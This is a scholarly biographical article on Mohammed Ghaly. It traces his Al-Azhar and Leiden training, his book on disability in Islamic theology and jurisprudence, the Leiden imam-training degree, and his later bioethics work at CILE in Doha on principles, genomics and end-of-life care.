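# Mohammed Ghaly: from Al-Azhar and Leiden to the Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics in Qatar

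## Training at Al-Azhar and Leiden, and the book on disability (1999–2010)

Mohammed Ghaly (b. 1976) is an Egyptian-trained scholar of Islamic ethics who works in Doha, Qatar. He is professor of Islam and biomedical ethics at Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), a research and graduate university within Qatar Foundation, and heads its Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE). His first book, a study of how Muslim theologians and jurists have understood disability, developed from his doctorate at Leiden University in the Netherlands.

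Ghaly took his first degree at Al-Azhar, the university and centre of Sunni Muslim learning in Cairo. His work draws on both Islamic theology and Islamic jurisprudence (*fiqh* in Arabic). Theologians reason about God, his attributes and his acts, including why he permits suffering. Jurists work out rules for conduct from scripture and other sources, and these rules cover more than a modern legal code does. Yuta Komura (小村優太, 2023), in a Japanese chapter on the history of disability in Islamic thought, explains that jurists class acts as obligatory, recommended, neutral, disliked or forbidden, whereas Japanese law does not address acts that are good but not required. Jurists argue from the Qur'an, hadith (reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds), scholarly consensus and analogy, and the four Sunni schools of law differ over how much weight to give these sources.

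A Muslim who wants to know whether Islamic law permits a treatment can ask a qualified scholar, a mufti, for a fatwa, which is a considered opinion on a question of religious law and is normally not binding. Scholars also deliberate in committee. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Rights of People with Disabilities in Islamic Jurisprudence* (2015), for example, came out of a session in Kuwait City at which the academy's council reviewed and debated research papers and adopted a resolution that opens by defining a person with a disability. Islamic bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences from within the Islamic tradition, draws on both fatwas and committee resolutions. The field was young when Ghaly entered it, and in *Islam en handicap*, a Dutch article for care professionals, Ghaly (2007) described Islamic medical ethics as a discipline still in vigorous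 development.

Hamad Bin Khalifa University's profile *Mohammed Ghaly* lists his degrees as a BA in Islamic Studies in English from Al-Azhar (1999), an MA cum laude from Leiden (2002) and a PhD from Leiden (2008). Umar Ryad, a historian of Islamic reform, took the same route, finishing the same English-language BA in 1998 and the Leiden MA in 2001, according to Zukunftsphilologie's *Umar Ryad*.

Ghaly began studying disability in 2001. By 2007, when he was already teaching at Leiden, he had been in touch with more than 150 people, including Muslims with disabilities, their relatives and professional carers. But his thesis, *Islam and disability* (2008), is a study of texts. P.S. van Koningsveld supervised the thesis, which is dated 27 February 2008.

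### A merciful God and disability

The theological half of the thesis has two parts. Under "speculative theology", Ghaly gathers attempts to explain why disability exists if God is almighty, just and merciful. Under "practical theology", he gathers advice on how to live with it. The first question is close to what European philosophers call theodicy, and Ghaly draws the comparison with Leibniz. But Muslim thinkers were concerned with God's character, and Tim Winter observes in *Evil and Suffering* that they seldom took suffering as a challenge to God's existence.

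Ghaly's account centres on *ta'lil*, the Arabic term for the search for wise purposes behind God's acts. In *Islam en handicap*, an article from his doctoral years, Ghaly (2005) groups theologians by whether they thought this search legitimate. Abu al-Hasan al-Ash'ari (d. 935–6), the founder of what became the leading Sunni school of theology, represents those who did not. On their view, an act is good because God commands it, and judging God by the standard for human conduct denies his power. Inquiry therefore ends early, as Ghaly remarks, and someone born blind should believe that a wise purpose exists, accept it and look no further.

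The Mu'tazilis, a rationalist school whose views also found a following among Twelver Shi'is, judged God by the same standard of justice as people. They first narrowed the range of disabilities for which God is responsible. People bring some on themselves, for instance through drink or drugs, and other people or animals cause others. Only the rest, such as blindness or leprosy that is nobody's fault, come from God, and what comes from God must be good, so either the person deserved the disability or will gain by it. Few Mu'tazilis accepted punishment as an explanation, and it could not explain every case, since prophets and animals also fall ill and cannot have earned a penalty. A minority defended it by supposing sins in earlier lives, but most rejected that and explained these disabilities by what the person would gain.

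The Mu'tazilis disagreed about what the gain was. Some said it was divine assistance (*lutf*). In their view, God gives sane adults hard but achievable duties so that they can earn a reward, and he must then give them whatever helps them fulfil those duties. Suffering helps by warning them of the life to come. Others said the gain was compensation (*'iwad*), which God gives after the pain so that inflicting it was not wrong. Komura takes three supporting arguments from Ghaly's book. The first is that a guardian may hurt a child for the child's own good without asking permission. The second is that the reward may be so large that anybody would choose the pain. The third is that a responsible adult who knows God knows that he compensates for pain, which amounts to giving permission. The third argument does not work for infants, who cannot give permission, so for children the Mu'tazilis would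 have to rely on one of the other two.

Most Muslim scholars, in Ghaly's account, took a middle course, holding that every divine decree has wisdom behind it, though human minds may not reach it. This group includes the Maturidis, the other large Sunni school of theology. Ghaly cites their founder, Abu Mansur al-Maturidi, who argued that evils and defects are themselves evidence of a creator, because they show that the world came from something other than itself. The Turkish article *A Theological Approche to Disability Issue* classifies the schools in a very similar way, with justice as the key idea for the Mu'tazilis, God's ownership of creation for the Ash'aris, and wisdom for the Maturidis and for the later scholars Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim. Komura calls the Ash'aris the middle party because he places them between Mu'tazili rationalism and strict traditionalism, while Ghaly puts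 al-Ash'ari at one end because his question is about purposes.

The middle course offered believers several possible purposes for disability, none of them certain in a given case. Disability may be a test of faith, which Ghaly calls the most common explanation among Muslims. It may bring a person to a rank in paradise that good deeds alone would not have earned. It may be a correction for the disobedient, but need not be. These scholars ruled out the explanation that a child's disability punishes the parents. Ghaly (2008), in *Islam en handicaps*, a Dutch summary of the thesis, bases this on Qur'an 6:164, which states that nobody carries another's burden. The commentator al-Qurtubi (d. 1272) read the verse as a rejection of the pre-Islamic custom of punishing people for what their parents, children or allies had done. The point had some urgency because Ghaly kept hearing from Muslim families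 in the Netherlands that a child's disability was a punishment for the parents, and he thought this belief could lead parents to hide a disabled child.

The Sufis, the mystics of Islam, appear mainly in the practical part; some of them saw no theological problem to solve. They taught the sufferer servanthood, then patience, then gratitude, which is the hardest. They argued that whoever thanks God for good health will stop thanking him when health fails, so gratitude must be directed to God and not to the gift. Komura retells a story about Sa'd ibn Abi Waqqas, a blind companion of the Prophet who was famous for having his prayers answered. When people asked why he did not pray for his sight, Sa'd laughed and replied that he loved what God had decreed more than his eyes. Komura also notes a drawback of this attitude, which is that it accepts things as they are and leads neither to treatment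 nor to social change, for which one has to turn to the jurists.

### Character, office, medicine and money

Classical jurists had no separate legal category for disabled people and mentioned them among the many groups exempt from certain duties. Ghaly therefore had to collect his material from passing remarks that used various names for disabled people.

Ghaly begins the legal half of the book with the dignity of disabled people, and addresses several hostile sayings attributed to al-Shafi'i (d. 820), founder of one of the four schools of law. One warns that paralysed, squinting and one-eyed people are hard to deal with, and others call such people devils. The sayings reflect physiognomy, a Greek pseudo-science that read character from appearance and treated a bodily defect as a sign of a matching defect in the soul. It reached the Arabic-speaking world during the ninth century. Ghaly argues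 that the attribution is false, because translators most probably put the Greek books into Arabic only after al-Shafi'i's death, his own writings contain nothing of the kind, and he both studied under disabled scholars and taught disabled students. Later members of his school expressed the opposite view. Al-Bujayrimi (d. 1806), for example, held that blindness of the heart harms faith but blindness of the eyes does not.

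In her review of *Islam and Disability*, Vardit Rispler-Chaim (2010) reports Ghaly's conclusion that physiognomy apparently did not influence the law, "at least in theory". The qualification is needed. Ghaly makes a fairly good case that those sayings were not al-Shafi'i's own, but somebody attributed them to him and others passed them on, presumably because they found them believable. In the article *Physiognomy*, Ghaly wrote that he knew of no earlier study that examined physiognomy together with the jurists' image of disabled people. A neighbouring chapter of the book deals with whether writing about people's disabilities amounts to slander. Ghaly (2006) had already discussed a sixteenth-century quarrel on this subject, over a book by Ibn Fahd, in *Writings on Disability in Islam*.

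Jurists judged fitness for office by whether a person could do the job, so changes in technology could change their answer. Komura, drawing on Ghaly's chapter, gives the example of the muezzin, who calls Muslims to the five daily prayers. The post was respected and sometimes well paid, and it required a suitable voice and exact knowledge of the prayer times. Before clocks, muezzins worked out those times from sunrise, sunset and the length of their own shadows, so some jurists concluded that a blind man could not serve. After mosques acquired minarets, a blind muezzin seemed preferable because a sighted one could look down into the neighbours' houses, and jurists reasoned that an assistant could tell the blind muezzin the time. Modern clocks have since removed the original objection, and loudspeakers have removed the advantage, because nobody needs to climb the minaret.

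Most jurists, however, did not allow a blind man to serve as a judge. Intellectual disability and mental illness were much greater barriers, since an employment contract requires a sound mind and the ability to tell things apart. Komura adds an example from his own reading. Al-Ghazali (d. 1111), a jurist of al-Shafi'i's school, lists the blind with children, slaves and the insane as people who cannot validly buy or sell, on the ground that a blind man trades in goods he has not seen. A blind man can trade through a sighted agent, but a child cannot trade even with a guardian's permission, and al-Ghazali treats the insane in the same way. He does not mention deaf people, although he insists on spoken offer and acceptance.

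The chapter on medicine concerns whether a disabled person should seek a cure or trust in God. Ghaly had met this question while working as a Muslim chaplain at Parnassia, a Dutch mental-health institution, where doctors asked him what to do about patients who refused medication on the grounds that God is the Healer. He answers from precedent. The Prophet told people to seek remedies and sent sick companions to al-Harith ibn Kalada, the best-known physician in Arabia. The caliph 'Umar consulted doctors for a man with leprosy, and they halted the disease without curing it. According to another saying, God sent down no illness without a remedy, which some people know and others do not. A believer can therefore admit that a condition is incurable today without doubting God.

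The same chapter discusses marriage between cousins, which raises the risk of some disabilities in children. Some traditions discourage it, but some scholars think the evidence is too weak to forbid or encourage it. According to Ghaly, both sides advise against a marriage that endangers the health of a spouse or future children, and agree that families with a hereditary disease should have medical tests first.

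The last substantive chapter is about money. The forms of support that jurists discuss include *nafaqa*, the maintenance that relatives owe one another, *zakat*, the obligatory alms, and *waqf*, an endowment for a family or a charity. Contemporary muftis debate whether a rich wife must pay her husband's medical bills. The law does not strictly require her to, but humane conduct suggests that she should.

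### Publication and reception

Routledge turned the thesis into a 254-page book. HBKU's research portal lists Ghaly's *Islam and disability* (2009) as published on 21 December 2009, while the publisher's page for Ghaly's *Islam and Disability* (2010) gives a 2010 copyright. Both are the same edition, released at the end of 2009. An Arabic translation followed in 2020.

Rispler-Chaim, a professor at the University of Haifa, was well placed to judge the book, having published *Disability in Islamic Law* in 2007. She called the research "thorough, intelligent, and meticulous" and the writing almost flawless. She thought the chapter on speculative theology was the strongest, but she had two complaints.

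Her first criticism is that the section on therapeutic measures, which touches on how far scientific medicine can cure disability, is too short for so important a subject. She has a point, as it runs only from page 125 to page 129. Readers can find more in Ghaly (2008), *Physical and Spiritual Treatment of Disability in Islam*, but that 39-page article is about what jurists thought of medicines and spiritual healing. It expands the legal discussion but does not really supply the medical one she wanted.

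Rispler-Chaim's second complaint is that the chapter on financial support does not mention that many disabled people can earn a living, which Muslim jurists have always recommended. This may well be a fair criticism of that chapter, but it does not hold against Ghaly's position, because he covers the point elsewhere. The book has a whole chapter on employability, which Rispler-Chaim summarises just before her complaint, and the Dutch summary of the thesis puts work first among sources of income. Ghaly writes there that jurists wanted disabled people to work unless their disability made the job impossible. In that case the family was to support them, then the community through alms, and finally the state. He also cites a United Nations finding that unemployment among disabled people reaches 80 percent in some countries.

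Ghaly himself raises a larger reservation. He finds a positive attitude in the theological and legal texts but grants that daily life in Muslim societies did not always match it, and he leaves it to historians to determine whether the texts shaped society or society shaped the texts. This seriously limits what his findings can show about how disabled Muslims lived. "Positive" describes only what scholars wrote, and some of their writing was less favourable, including the sayings attributed to al-Shafi'i and al-Ghazali's list. In a later article, *Disability in the Islamic Tradition*, Ghaly put more emphasis on the difference between pre-modern ideas of "physical/mental otherness" and the modern notion of disability, which should make readers more cautious about judging medieval jurists by present-day standards.

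Scholars have continued to use the book. HBKU's portal lists 19 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. That is not many, but the field is small and some scholars rely on the book heavily. Komura acknowledges that his survey of law, theology, Sufism and philosophy owes much to it. Margaret Austen, a law student in Boston with a congenital vision impairment, drew on Ghaly, Rispler-Chaim and the early jurists in a 2021 law-journal comment on disability in Islamic law.

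## Teaching at Leiden, the turn to bioethics and the move to Doha (2005–2014)

Ghaly had been on the staff at Leiden for about two years when he finished his thesis there. He started while Leiden was preparing a new degree in Islamic theology. Pages from his later employer, Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), differ on his first job. An older staff profile lists him as study adviser to the Islamic theology department from January to August 2006, and then as lecturer until October 2007. The HBKU research portal lists him as programme coordinator in 2005–2006 and omits the lectureship. Both list him as a faculty member from 2007 to 2013, though an old CILE biography starts that post in 2008. According to the portal, he rose from "rank 2" to "rank 1" in 2011. These are presumably the two grades of *universitair docent*, roughly an assistant professor, the title he still held in 2013.

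The new degree grew out of Dutch politicians' long-held wish to train imams at home instead of bringing them from abroad. Ghaly (2011), in *Training Imams in Europe*, explains that Leiden's own lecturers taught theology as an academic subject, while the churches appointed others to train clergy. Leiden proposed the same division for Islam, with Islamic organisations adding imam training later. The government granted 2.6 million euros for the academic part in January 2006, and teaching began that September under van Koningsveld, Ghaly's supervisor, with Ghaly and Umar Ryad as lecturers.

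The three of them also had to find Muslim partners. An organisation that ran Moroccan mosques approached them in early 2007, and they recruited a Turkish one because they doubted that the government would back a plan with only Moroccan support. Future imams from the two communities would study different schools of law and theology. Students could also choose to train as spiritual counsellors for hospitals and prisons instead of as imams. The organisations submitted the plan in October 2008. The minister replied that the law allowed the state to fund clergy training only for seven listed religious groups, which did not include Islam. Parliament removed the restriction in June 2009, but the ministry had still not decided by the time of Ghaly's account.

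Ghaly, who was a party to the negotiations, thought the academic degree was becoming popular. Maurits Berger, who took over the programme in 2008, gives a gloomier account in *Shifting Paradigms in Islamic Higher Education in Europe* (2021). He recalls that Muslim students checked what he taught with his two Muslim colleagues, evidently Ghaly and Ryad, while non-Muslim students checked his colleagues' teaching with him. Some staff in other departments worried that believing Muslims might be too biased to teach Islam, although nobody raised this about the Christians who taught Christian theology. Students also knew that the money came from anti-radicalisation funds. *Training imams in the Netherlands*, a study based on a sample of lecturers, imams and officials, likewise attributes the failure of the Dutch programmes to distrust of the government's motives and doubts about non-Muslim academics.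 In 2012 Leiden decided to close the degree because too few students enrolled, and it gave current students until 2014 to finish.

### Writing for Dutch care workers

During these years Ghaly also wrote articles in Dutch, based on talks to care organisations, for people who cared for disabled Muslims. In the 2007 article on practical themes, he discusses parents who see a disabled child as a divine favour and do everything for the child, who then never learns to dress or eat alone. He answers them with a Qur'anic verse according to which people receive only what they strive for. Other families find a disabled relative a spouse from the country of origin, hoping that marriage will bring improvement and that the spouse will share the care. Ghaly finds no absolute rule on this in the sources, but he argues that marrying off a severely disabled person who shows no interest in marriage, just to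 pass on the care, goes against the purposes of marriage in Islam. Both partners must know the medical facts and consent, and a deceived spouse may end the marriage and claim compensation.

Ghaly (2008), in *Visies op mensen met verstandelijke beperkingen binnen de islamitische traditie*, describes five views of intellectual disability in Islamic sources. In one, the disabled person is holy. Some mystics loved God so intensely that their neighbours thought them mad, and people later reasoned the other way and took disability as a sign of holiness. The word *majdhub*, meaning someone God has drawn close, still carries both senses. In the opposite view, the disabled person is an outcast, and medieval historians describe people who were beaten, chained and shut in small cells or even animal pens.

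The comic figure comes from collections of anecdotes. Ibn al-Jawzi, a twelfth-century scholar, wrote one partly to entertain. Ghaly defends him by arguing that he also told funny stories about judges, imams and political leaders, and would surely have been prosecuted if the book had insulted them. This argument is weak, because the lack of a prosecution shows at most that powerful people did not mind. Jurists regard a person with an intellectual disability as someone in need, who has a claim to support if poor. They think even a rich person with such a disability needs help, because a guardian has to approve any financial transaction.

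Ghaly's main example of an ordinary person is Hibban ibn Munqidh, who bought and sold at the market in the Prophet's time. The Prophet told the traders to take Hibban's condition into account and not to cheat him. In another report, a companion called a passing man *majnun*, which was the usual word for someone who had lost his reason and also an insult. The Prophet objected that the man was afflicted, and that the real *majnun* was whoever disobeyed God.

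Ghaly calls it irresponsible to present any one of the five as typical of the Islamic tradition, since all of them existed to varying degrees across its history. Yet he also writes that the ordinary person seems to have been dominant, certainly in the Prophet's lifetime. These claims are hard to reconcile, and his evidence for the second is thin. He does reject one bad argument for it, made by the Moroccan scholar Mustafa Ibn Hamza, who cited a Qur'anic verse about male servants without sexual desire to show that people with intellectual disabilities mixed freely with others. Ghaly replies that the verse does not mention them, and that this reading portrays them as people without sexuality.

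Ghaly acknowledges that *majnun* was more a social label than a medical one, and that it covered ecstatic mystics and people driven mad by love. Much of the material on holy fools is therefore not about intellectual disability in the modern sense. Ghaly thought the five views could help care workers understand how families behaved, but admitted that researchers still had to find out how common each was among Dutch Muslims. Care workers could use the views as possibilities to ask about, but not to predict what a given family believed.

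### From disability to bioethics

In a 2015 interview with the Doha magazine Qatar Today (*Islamic Signposts*), Ghaly could not say exactly what had attracted him to bioethics. He recalled that at Leiden he had worked on how Islam says people should treat the elderly, and then on disability. While writing his thesis chapter on medical treatment, he realised that the field "needed some work", and he later received a grant to study it. When CILE posted the interview, it warned that the magazine had missed some scholarly nuances. But this part of his account fits his publications, which include a 2001 master's thesis on the financial rights of the aged.

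Ghaly also told Qatar Today that until the 1980s, religious scholars handled medical questions like questions about prayer or fasting, by looking for an answer in the manuals of jurisprudence. He saw this as a problem because the manuals contain nothing direct on cloning or in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and scholars who knew little biology could easily misunderstand the question. Scholars first rejected IVF, for example, because they felt that conception in a dish violated the child's dignity and marginalised intimacy between couples. After they began to deliberate with scientists, they did not raise those objections again, and they accepted IVF in principle for married couples. Ghaly thinks the scholars were reacting from shock at first and changed their minds once they were better informed. That is plausible, but the objection about dignity was moral, and knowing more biology does not by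 itself answer it.

The grant was a Veni, an early-career award from the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research. It funded a project on the interplay of Islam and the West in biomedical ethics. Hamad Bin Khalifa University dates the project to 2012–2016, and by those dates it ended three years after he left his Leiden post. He had evidently begun the work before the funding started. By June 2012, according to Georgetown University in Qatar's conference programme *Islamic Bioethics* (2012), he had already published first results and edited a journal issue on the ethics of organ transplantation. He had also been teaching since 2011 on a European master's degree in bioethics that several universities ran jointly.

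Ghaly's link with Doha came through a library project. In 2009 Georgetown University's libraries in Washington and Doha began building a database called Islamic Medical and Scientific Ethics, funded by the Qatar National Research Fund. Georgetown University in Qatar's *History* describes the aim as finding, cataloguing and indexing sources in several languages. Ghaly joined as research consultant. The staff had collected more than 1,700 works by the time he wrote about the project in 2013. Georgetown University Library's *Islamic Medical and Scientific Ethics (IMSE)* now puts the figure above 5,000.

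Ghaly's consultancy and his Leiden project overlapped, and he proposed a conference on their common subject. The same Qatari fund paid for it, and it took place at Georgetown's Doha campus on 24 and 25 June 2012. The speakers included two jurists from Al-Azhar, the head of the Saudi organ transplant centre and the director of Qatar's biobank. Ghaly spoke on what Muslim religious scholars had said about AIDS. He also chaired the opening session. Its three speakers included Tariq Ramadan and Jasser Auda, then the director and deputy director of CILE, so Ghaly knew the centre's leaders more than a year before he joined it.

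### The state of the field in 2013

A selection of the papers appeared in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, in September 2013. In his introduction, *Islamic Bioethics in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), Ghaly argues that the field is "in good health". He measures its progress from 1993, when Vardit Rispler-Chaim, who later reviewed his book on disability, published a study of Islamic medical ethics. She had to begin by asking whether such a thing existed. Her sources were scattered fatwas from Egyptian newspapers and periodicals, and she left out subjects such as genetic engineering and ageing because she could not find enough on them.

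Ghaly writes that by 2013 the shortage had given way to "mass-production". Prominent religious scholars had written whole books on medical questions, students in Muslim countries were writing dissertations on them, and charities were paying to publish some of these. Conferences in Haifa, Pennsylvania, Ankara and Leiden had led to books and journal articles in the West, and research funds in Qatar and the Netherlands were supporting work on the subject. Researchers now had trouble finding their way through the material, and the Georgetown database was meant to help them.

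This is good evidence that the field had grown, but weaker evidence of its quality. Ghaly cites a survey of medical journals by Hasan Shanawani and Mohammad Khalil, who found dozens of relevant articles but criticised their standard. Ghaly also had a stake in the field he was describing, as the holder of the Dutch grant and a consultant to the database. He was perhaps too quick to say that it was becoming insignificant whether Islamic bioethics exists. Sherine Hamdy, an anthropologist who had studied organ transplants in Egypt, gave a talk at his own conference on whether it makes sense to speak of an "Islamic bioethics", but his introduction does not address her question.

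Ghaly is more critical when he turns to the future, drawing on two of the conference speakers. Henk ten Have, a Dutch bioethicist, argued that the field had concentrated on new technologies and needed a broader framework to deal with poverty, hunger, pandemics and environmental damage. Ghaly puts the point in Islamic terms, saying that most authors asked only whether a practice such as abortion or cloning was permissible. He wanted them also to consider the higher objectives of Islamic law (*maqasid al-shari'a*), the general purposes its rules serve, so that they could address problems that are not about a single medical act.

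Willem Drees, a philosopher of religion at Leiden and *Zygon*'s editor, had noticed that the authors hardly discussed how to interpret scripture and did almost no independent philosophy. Ghaly accepted this too. He observed that almost all the participants were either biomedical scientists or religious scholars, and he wanted theologians and philosophers of religion to join the experts in law. The request was natural for someone whose first book had treated theology and law side by side. Adding scientists to a panel of jurists supplies facts but not philosophy, which is a limit of the joint deliberation he later praised to *Qatar Today*.

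### CILE and the appointments in Doha

Qatar Foundation launched CILE, the centre that hired him, in Doha on 15 January 2012 as part of its Faculty of Islamic Studies, which later became HBKU's College of Islamic Studies. The foundation's chairperson, Sheikha Moza bint Nasser, opened the centre. Her speech, *Opening of Centre for Islamic Law and Ethics* (2012), linked its purpose to the recent upheavals in the Arab world, which had made people reconsider their opinions about justice, rights and dignity. She wanted its staff to work with other disciplines on Islamic ethical frameworks, and warned them against becoming a private think tank that benefited nobody outside. In the official announcement, Sheikha Moza bint Nasser's *Qatar Foundation launches new Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics(CILE)*, the founders claim that it is the first centre of its kind in the world.

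CILE brings together "scholars of the text", who know the religious sources, and "scholars of the context", who know the subject in question. Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE)* lists twelve fields, among them bioethics, economics, food, gender and the arts, and gives the higher objectives of Islamic law a central place. This approach was close to what Ghaly was recommending in *Zygon*, where he mentions a January 2013 CILE seminar. At that seminar, Tom Beauchamp, co-author of the best-known Western textbook on the principles of biomedical ethics, debated with Muslim religious scholars and physicians.

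Ghaly went directly from assistant professor to professor of Islam and biomedical ethics in September 2013. In March 2014 he also became CILE's academic director, overseeing all of its research. One Hamad Bin Khalifa University page lists him as head of the centre from 2014, but the university's current profile, *Dr. Mohammed Ghaly*, separates the two posts and dates his headship from 2022. In bioethics he wanted to replace case-by-case answers with guiding principles that scholars could apply to any new technology.

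The job also brought Ghaly closer to regulators and lawmakers. By 2015, CILE had seats on the boards that approved human-subject research at two medical institutions in Qatar, and had helped draft a national law on such research. Ghaly told Qatar Today that Gulf legislation often copied American and European restrictions unnecessarily. His example was research on human embryos, which he said Islamic tradition allows until the fortieth day, before the embryo is thought to receive a soul. The magazine may have lost some nuance here, because Muslim scholars disagree about when ensoulment happens.

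In the same interview he said that in the Netherlands "Islamic bioethics was hardly needed". Dutch doctors had wanted to know how to handle certain issues with Muslim patients, whereas in Qatar a treatment that seemed to contradict Islam could provoke a backlash from the whole society. The contrast is fair for public policy, but it understates the value of his earlier work. In 2008 he had found the available information on disabled Muslims in the Netherlands alarming, and reported that they and their carers had long been dissatisfied with the care.

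## The edited volumes, the genomics book and the Journal of Islamic Ethics (2013–2025)

The January 2013 seminar at which Tom Beauchamp debated with Muslim scholars and physicians led to the first book Ghaly edited in Doha. Beauchamp and his co-author James Childress hold that four principles should guide medical decisions. Doctors should respect patients' informed choices (autonomy), help them (beneficence), avoid harming them (non-maleficence), and share out benefits, risks and costs fairly (justice). No principle automatically outranks the others, so a doctor whose patient refuses a life-saving transfusion has to weigh autonomy against beneficence. Beauchamp and Childress also think the principles belong to a "common morality" that holds for everybody, whatever their religion, which raises the question of what a religious tradition could add.

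Ghaly (2016) opens *Islamic Perspectives on the Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with a review of earlier answers, which he believed was the first of its kind. Some authors had formulated principles compatible with the Islamic tradition, while others had tried to extract principles from the tradition itself. He later cited this review for examples of a shortcut he dislikes, in which authors adopt or reject a Western theory wholesale and then quote a few passages of scripture to show that it does or does not fit Islam.

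The volume also includes a case for universal principles and a response on whether religion has a place in them. The contributors also examined how far Islamic legal thought could "enrich" the four principles through the higher objectives of Islamic law and through legal maxims, which are general rules that jurists have drawn from many earlier rulings. The higher objectives are to protect religion, life, wealth, intellect and offspring. Protecting life is close to beneficence and non-maleficence, so the two systems fit together easily on that point.

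Autonomy is harder to fit in. Ghaly (2024), in *Islamic Ethics and Incidental Findings*, compares the autonomous person with the *mukallaf*, a person of sound mind who has religious duties. Both make their own decisions and answer for them. But a believer accepts that God knows better what is beneficial, so a medical intervention needs God's permission as well as the patient's consent. Actively ending a patient's life is therefore wrong even if the patient gave valid consent. Here Islamic ethics restricts the principle of autonomy as well as enriching it, whereas many secular bioethicists would respect the patient's decision.

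### Scholars and scientists

According to one legal maxim, a ruling on something depends on first perceiving it correctly. Jurists therefore need doctors, but the maxim does not settle how much the doctors should decide. Ghaly took up this problem in a lecture at Imperial College London on "conflating" the biomedical and the religious. Seed reports in *Contemporary Islamic Bioethics* that when scientists and religious scholars began to deliberate together, the scientists were supposed to explain the facts. But they also argued about how to apply scripture and so, in Seed's summary, "infringed upon" the scholars' role. Ghaly told his audience that the scholars still could not do without the scientists, because medicine has become very complicated and most of the authoritative sources are in English. He called the scientists "co-muftis" in the title of a 2015 article.

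Ghaly (2019), in *Islamic Ethics and the Genome Question*, traces the problem to a fatwa of 1910. Early jurists had accepted that a pregnancy could last for years. A Tunisian reader wrote to Rashid Rida, the reformist editor of the journal *al-Manar*, because European doctors in his country said this was impossible. Rida sided with the doctors and warned that clinging to the old opinion would discredit Islamic law among non-Muslims and Muslims studying medicine. The reader had expected a physician friend of Rida's to handle the medical half of the question, and Ghaly suspects from the wording that a physician did help. Most jurists and Islamic institutions now put the maximum length of pregnancy at 47 weeks.

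A detail in Ghaly's 2024 book complicates this apparently simple correction of fact. The jurist al-Qarafi (d. 1285) admitted that adultery was a far more likely explanation than a two-year pregnancy. He wrote that jurists preferred the unlikely explanation because God is kind and wants people's failings concealed. If al-Qarafi was right about their motives, the old limit was partly a moral choice, and the doctors who corrected the biology also reduced the protection that the law gave to some women. It is hard to limit scientists to questions of fact when a rule combines fact and mercy.

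Ghaly prefers collective *ijtihad*, in which scholars and scientists reason together to reach a religious judgement on a new question. In IslamiCity's *A Multifaceted Approach to Islamic Bioethics*, he returns to marriage between cousins, which many scholars permit. After geneticists warned of the risks, many Muslim countries introduced genetic testing before marriage, and religious scholars encouraged couples to take it. But this was an easy case, because the marriage remains lawful after a test and the couple still decides whether to go ahead. Ghaly is clearer about how the scientists' role grew than about where it should stop.

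### The Genome Question

*Islamic Ethics and the Genome Question* came out in November 2018 with a 2019 copyright date, so references to it differ by a year. Its twelve chapters, three of them in Arabic, grew out of a CILE seminar held from 3 to 5 April 2017. Ghaly uses the term "Genome Question" to cover whether a particular test is permissible, as well as what makes people human, whether the genome is related to the soul, and whether people may try to improve their own nature.

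Ghaly wrote the first two chapters. The second covers the meetings at which scholars and scientists had discussed genomics since the early 1990s, and identifies two attitudes. The cautious side regarded genetic technologies as forbidden until shown otherwise, and wanted Muslims to wait for concrete results. The other side saw genomics as beneficial knowledge and therefore as a collective duty, meaning that the Muslim community must ensure some of its members pursue it. Both sides wanted religious limits on the research. Ghaly observes that the second attitude proved more appealing, especially in the Gulf, where Qatar launched a national genome programme in 2013. This is evidence about policy, but it doesn't show that the second side had the better argument, because some of the reasons he reports for joining in were strategic, such as the fear of falling behind richer countries and the hope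 of reviving the golden age of Islamic science, and don't answer the cautious side's worries.

The other contributors include physicians, philosophers and specialists in Islamic law. Aasim Padela, an American emergency physician and bioethicist, argues that the ethical conclusions of Western writers on genetics depend on whether they tacitly picture a human being as a store of data, a reproductive organism or an evolving biological entity. He wants Muslim authors to examine these assumptions as well as weigh benefits and harms.

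The Arabic chapters show how far Muslim authors can differ over changing the genome. Saadia Bendenia, an Algerian sociologist, sees no problem in making people taller or stronger, because the Qur'an describes earlier generations as larger than people today. Abbas Ameir, an Iraqi specialist in the Qur'an, is more careful. He links a person's physical make-up (*khilqa*) to their morals (*khuluq*), so editing the genome could change character, and he counts human freedom of choice among the things that nobody should alter. The Algerian philosopher Amara Naceur cites Noah's very long life to show that prolonging life is not unnatural in itself, but worries that the old would keep the best positions and leave no room for the young. All three draw on the Qur'an, which suggests that quoting it will not settle the matter.

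Ghaly also invited the Dutch philosopher Hub Zwart and the Christian bioethicist Trevor Stammers, and had them exchange written responses with the contributors writing on Islam. He acknowledges that he could find no expert on Sufism who was interested in genomics, and that the book has no contributions from social scientists, partly because genomics was too new in Muslim countries for them to have much to study. He has since helped to fill the gap in social science. Hamad Bin Khalifa University lists a 2025 article by S. Shaheen and Ghaly on people's experiences of genetic screening in the Gulf.

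The volume was less independent of CILE than its publication by Brill might suggest. It was the first in a book series whose editorial board came from HBKU. CILE sponsored its publication, and the managing editor was van Koningsveld, Ghaly's former supervisor. Brill, however, managed the peer review.

### Care at the end of life

In the third edited volume, *End-of-Life Care, Dying and Death in the Islamic Moral Tradition*, Ghaly (2022) asks how doctors' ability to manage a dying patient's symptoms and to prolong or hasten death affects long-established moral concepts. The seminar behind the book took place in October 2020. In *Introduction*, Ghaly (2022) recalls that the participants had to meet online and work through lockdowns while the pandemic was killing people around them.

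In his own chapter in the volume, titled *End-of-Life Care, Dying and Death in Islamic Ethics*, Ghaly (2022) sides with critics of the field's narrow focus on what is permitted, as he had in *Zygon* nine years earlier. He calls for moving from a "thin" discussion dominated by jurisprudence to a "thick" one that uses several disciplines, depending on the question.

### Incidental findings

Ghaly's second monograph is his most detailed attempt at this thicker kind of bioethics. He defines an incidental finding as something that researchers or doctors learn from a person's genes without looking for it, and that lies outside the purpose of the study or test. It need not concern health. He excludes the tests that companies sell directly to customers because they also raise commercial questions.

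The book followed two grants from the Qatar National Research Fund, which Hamad Bin Khalifa University lists as "Indigenizing Genomics in the Gulf Region" (2015–2019) and "Genomics, Islamic Ethics and Public Engagement" (2018–2021). The first supported the 2017 seminar and the genome volume. In that work Ghaly found that from 1993 to 2013 Muslim scholars had mainly debated whether Muslims should take part in genomics, and had hardly discussed practical problems such as incidental findings. The link with the second grant is looser, although the grant's aim of closing gaps in knowledge and communication suits a book written for both geneticists and specialists in Islam.

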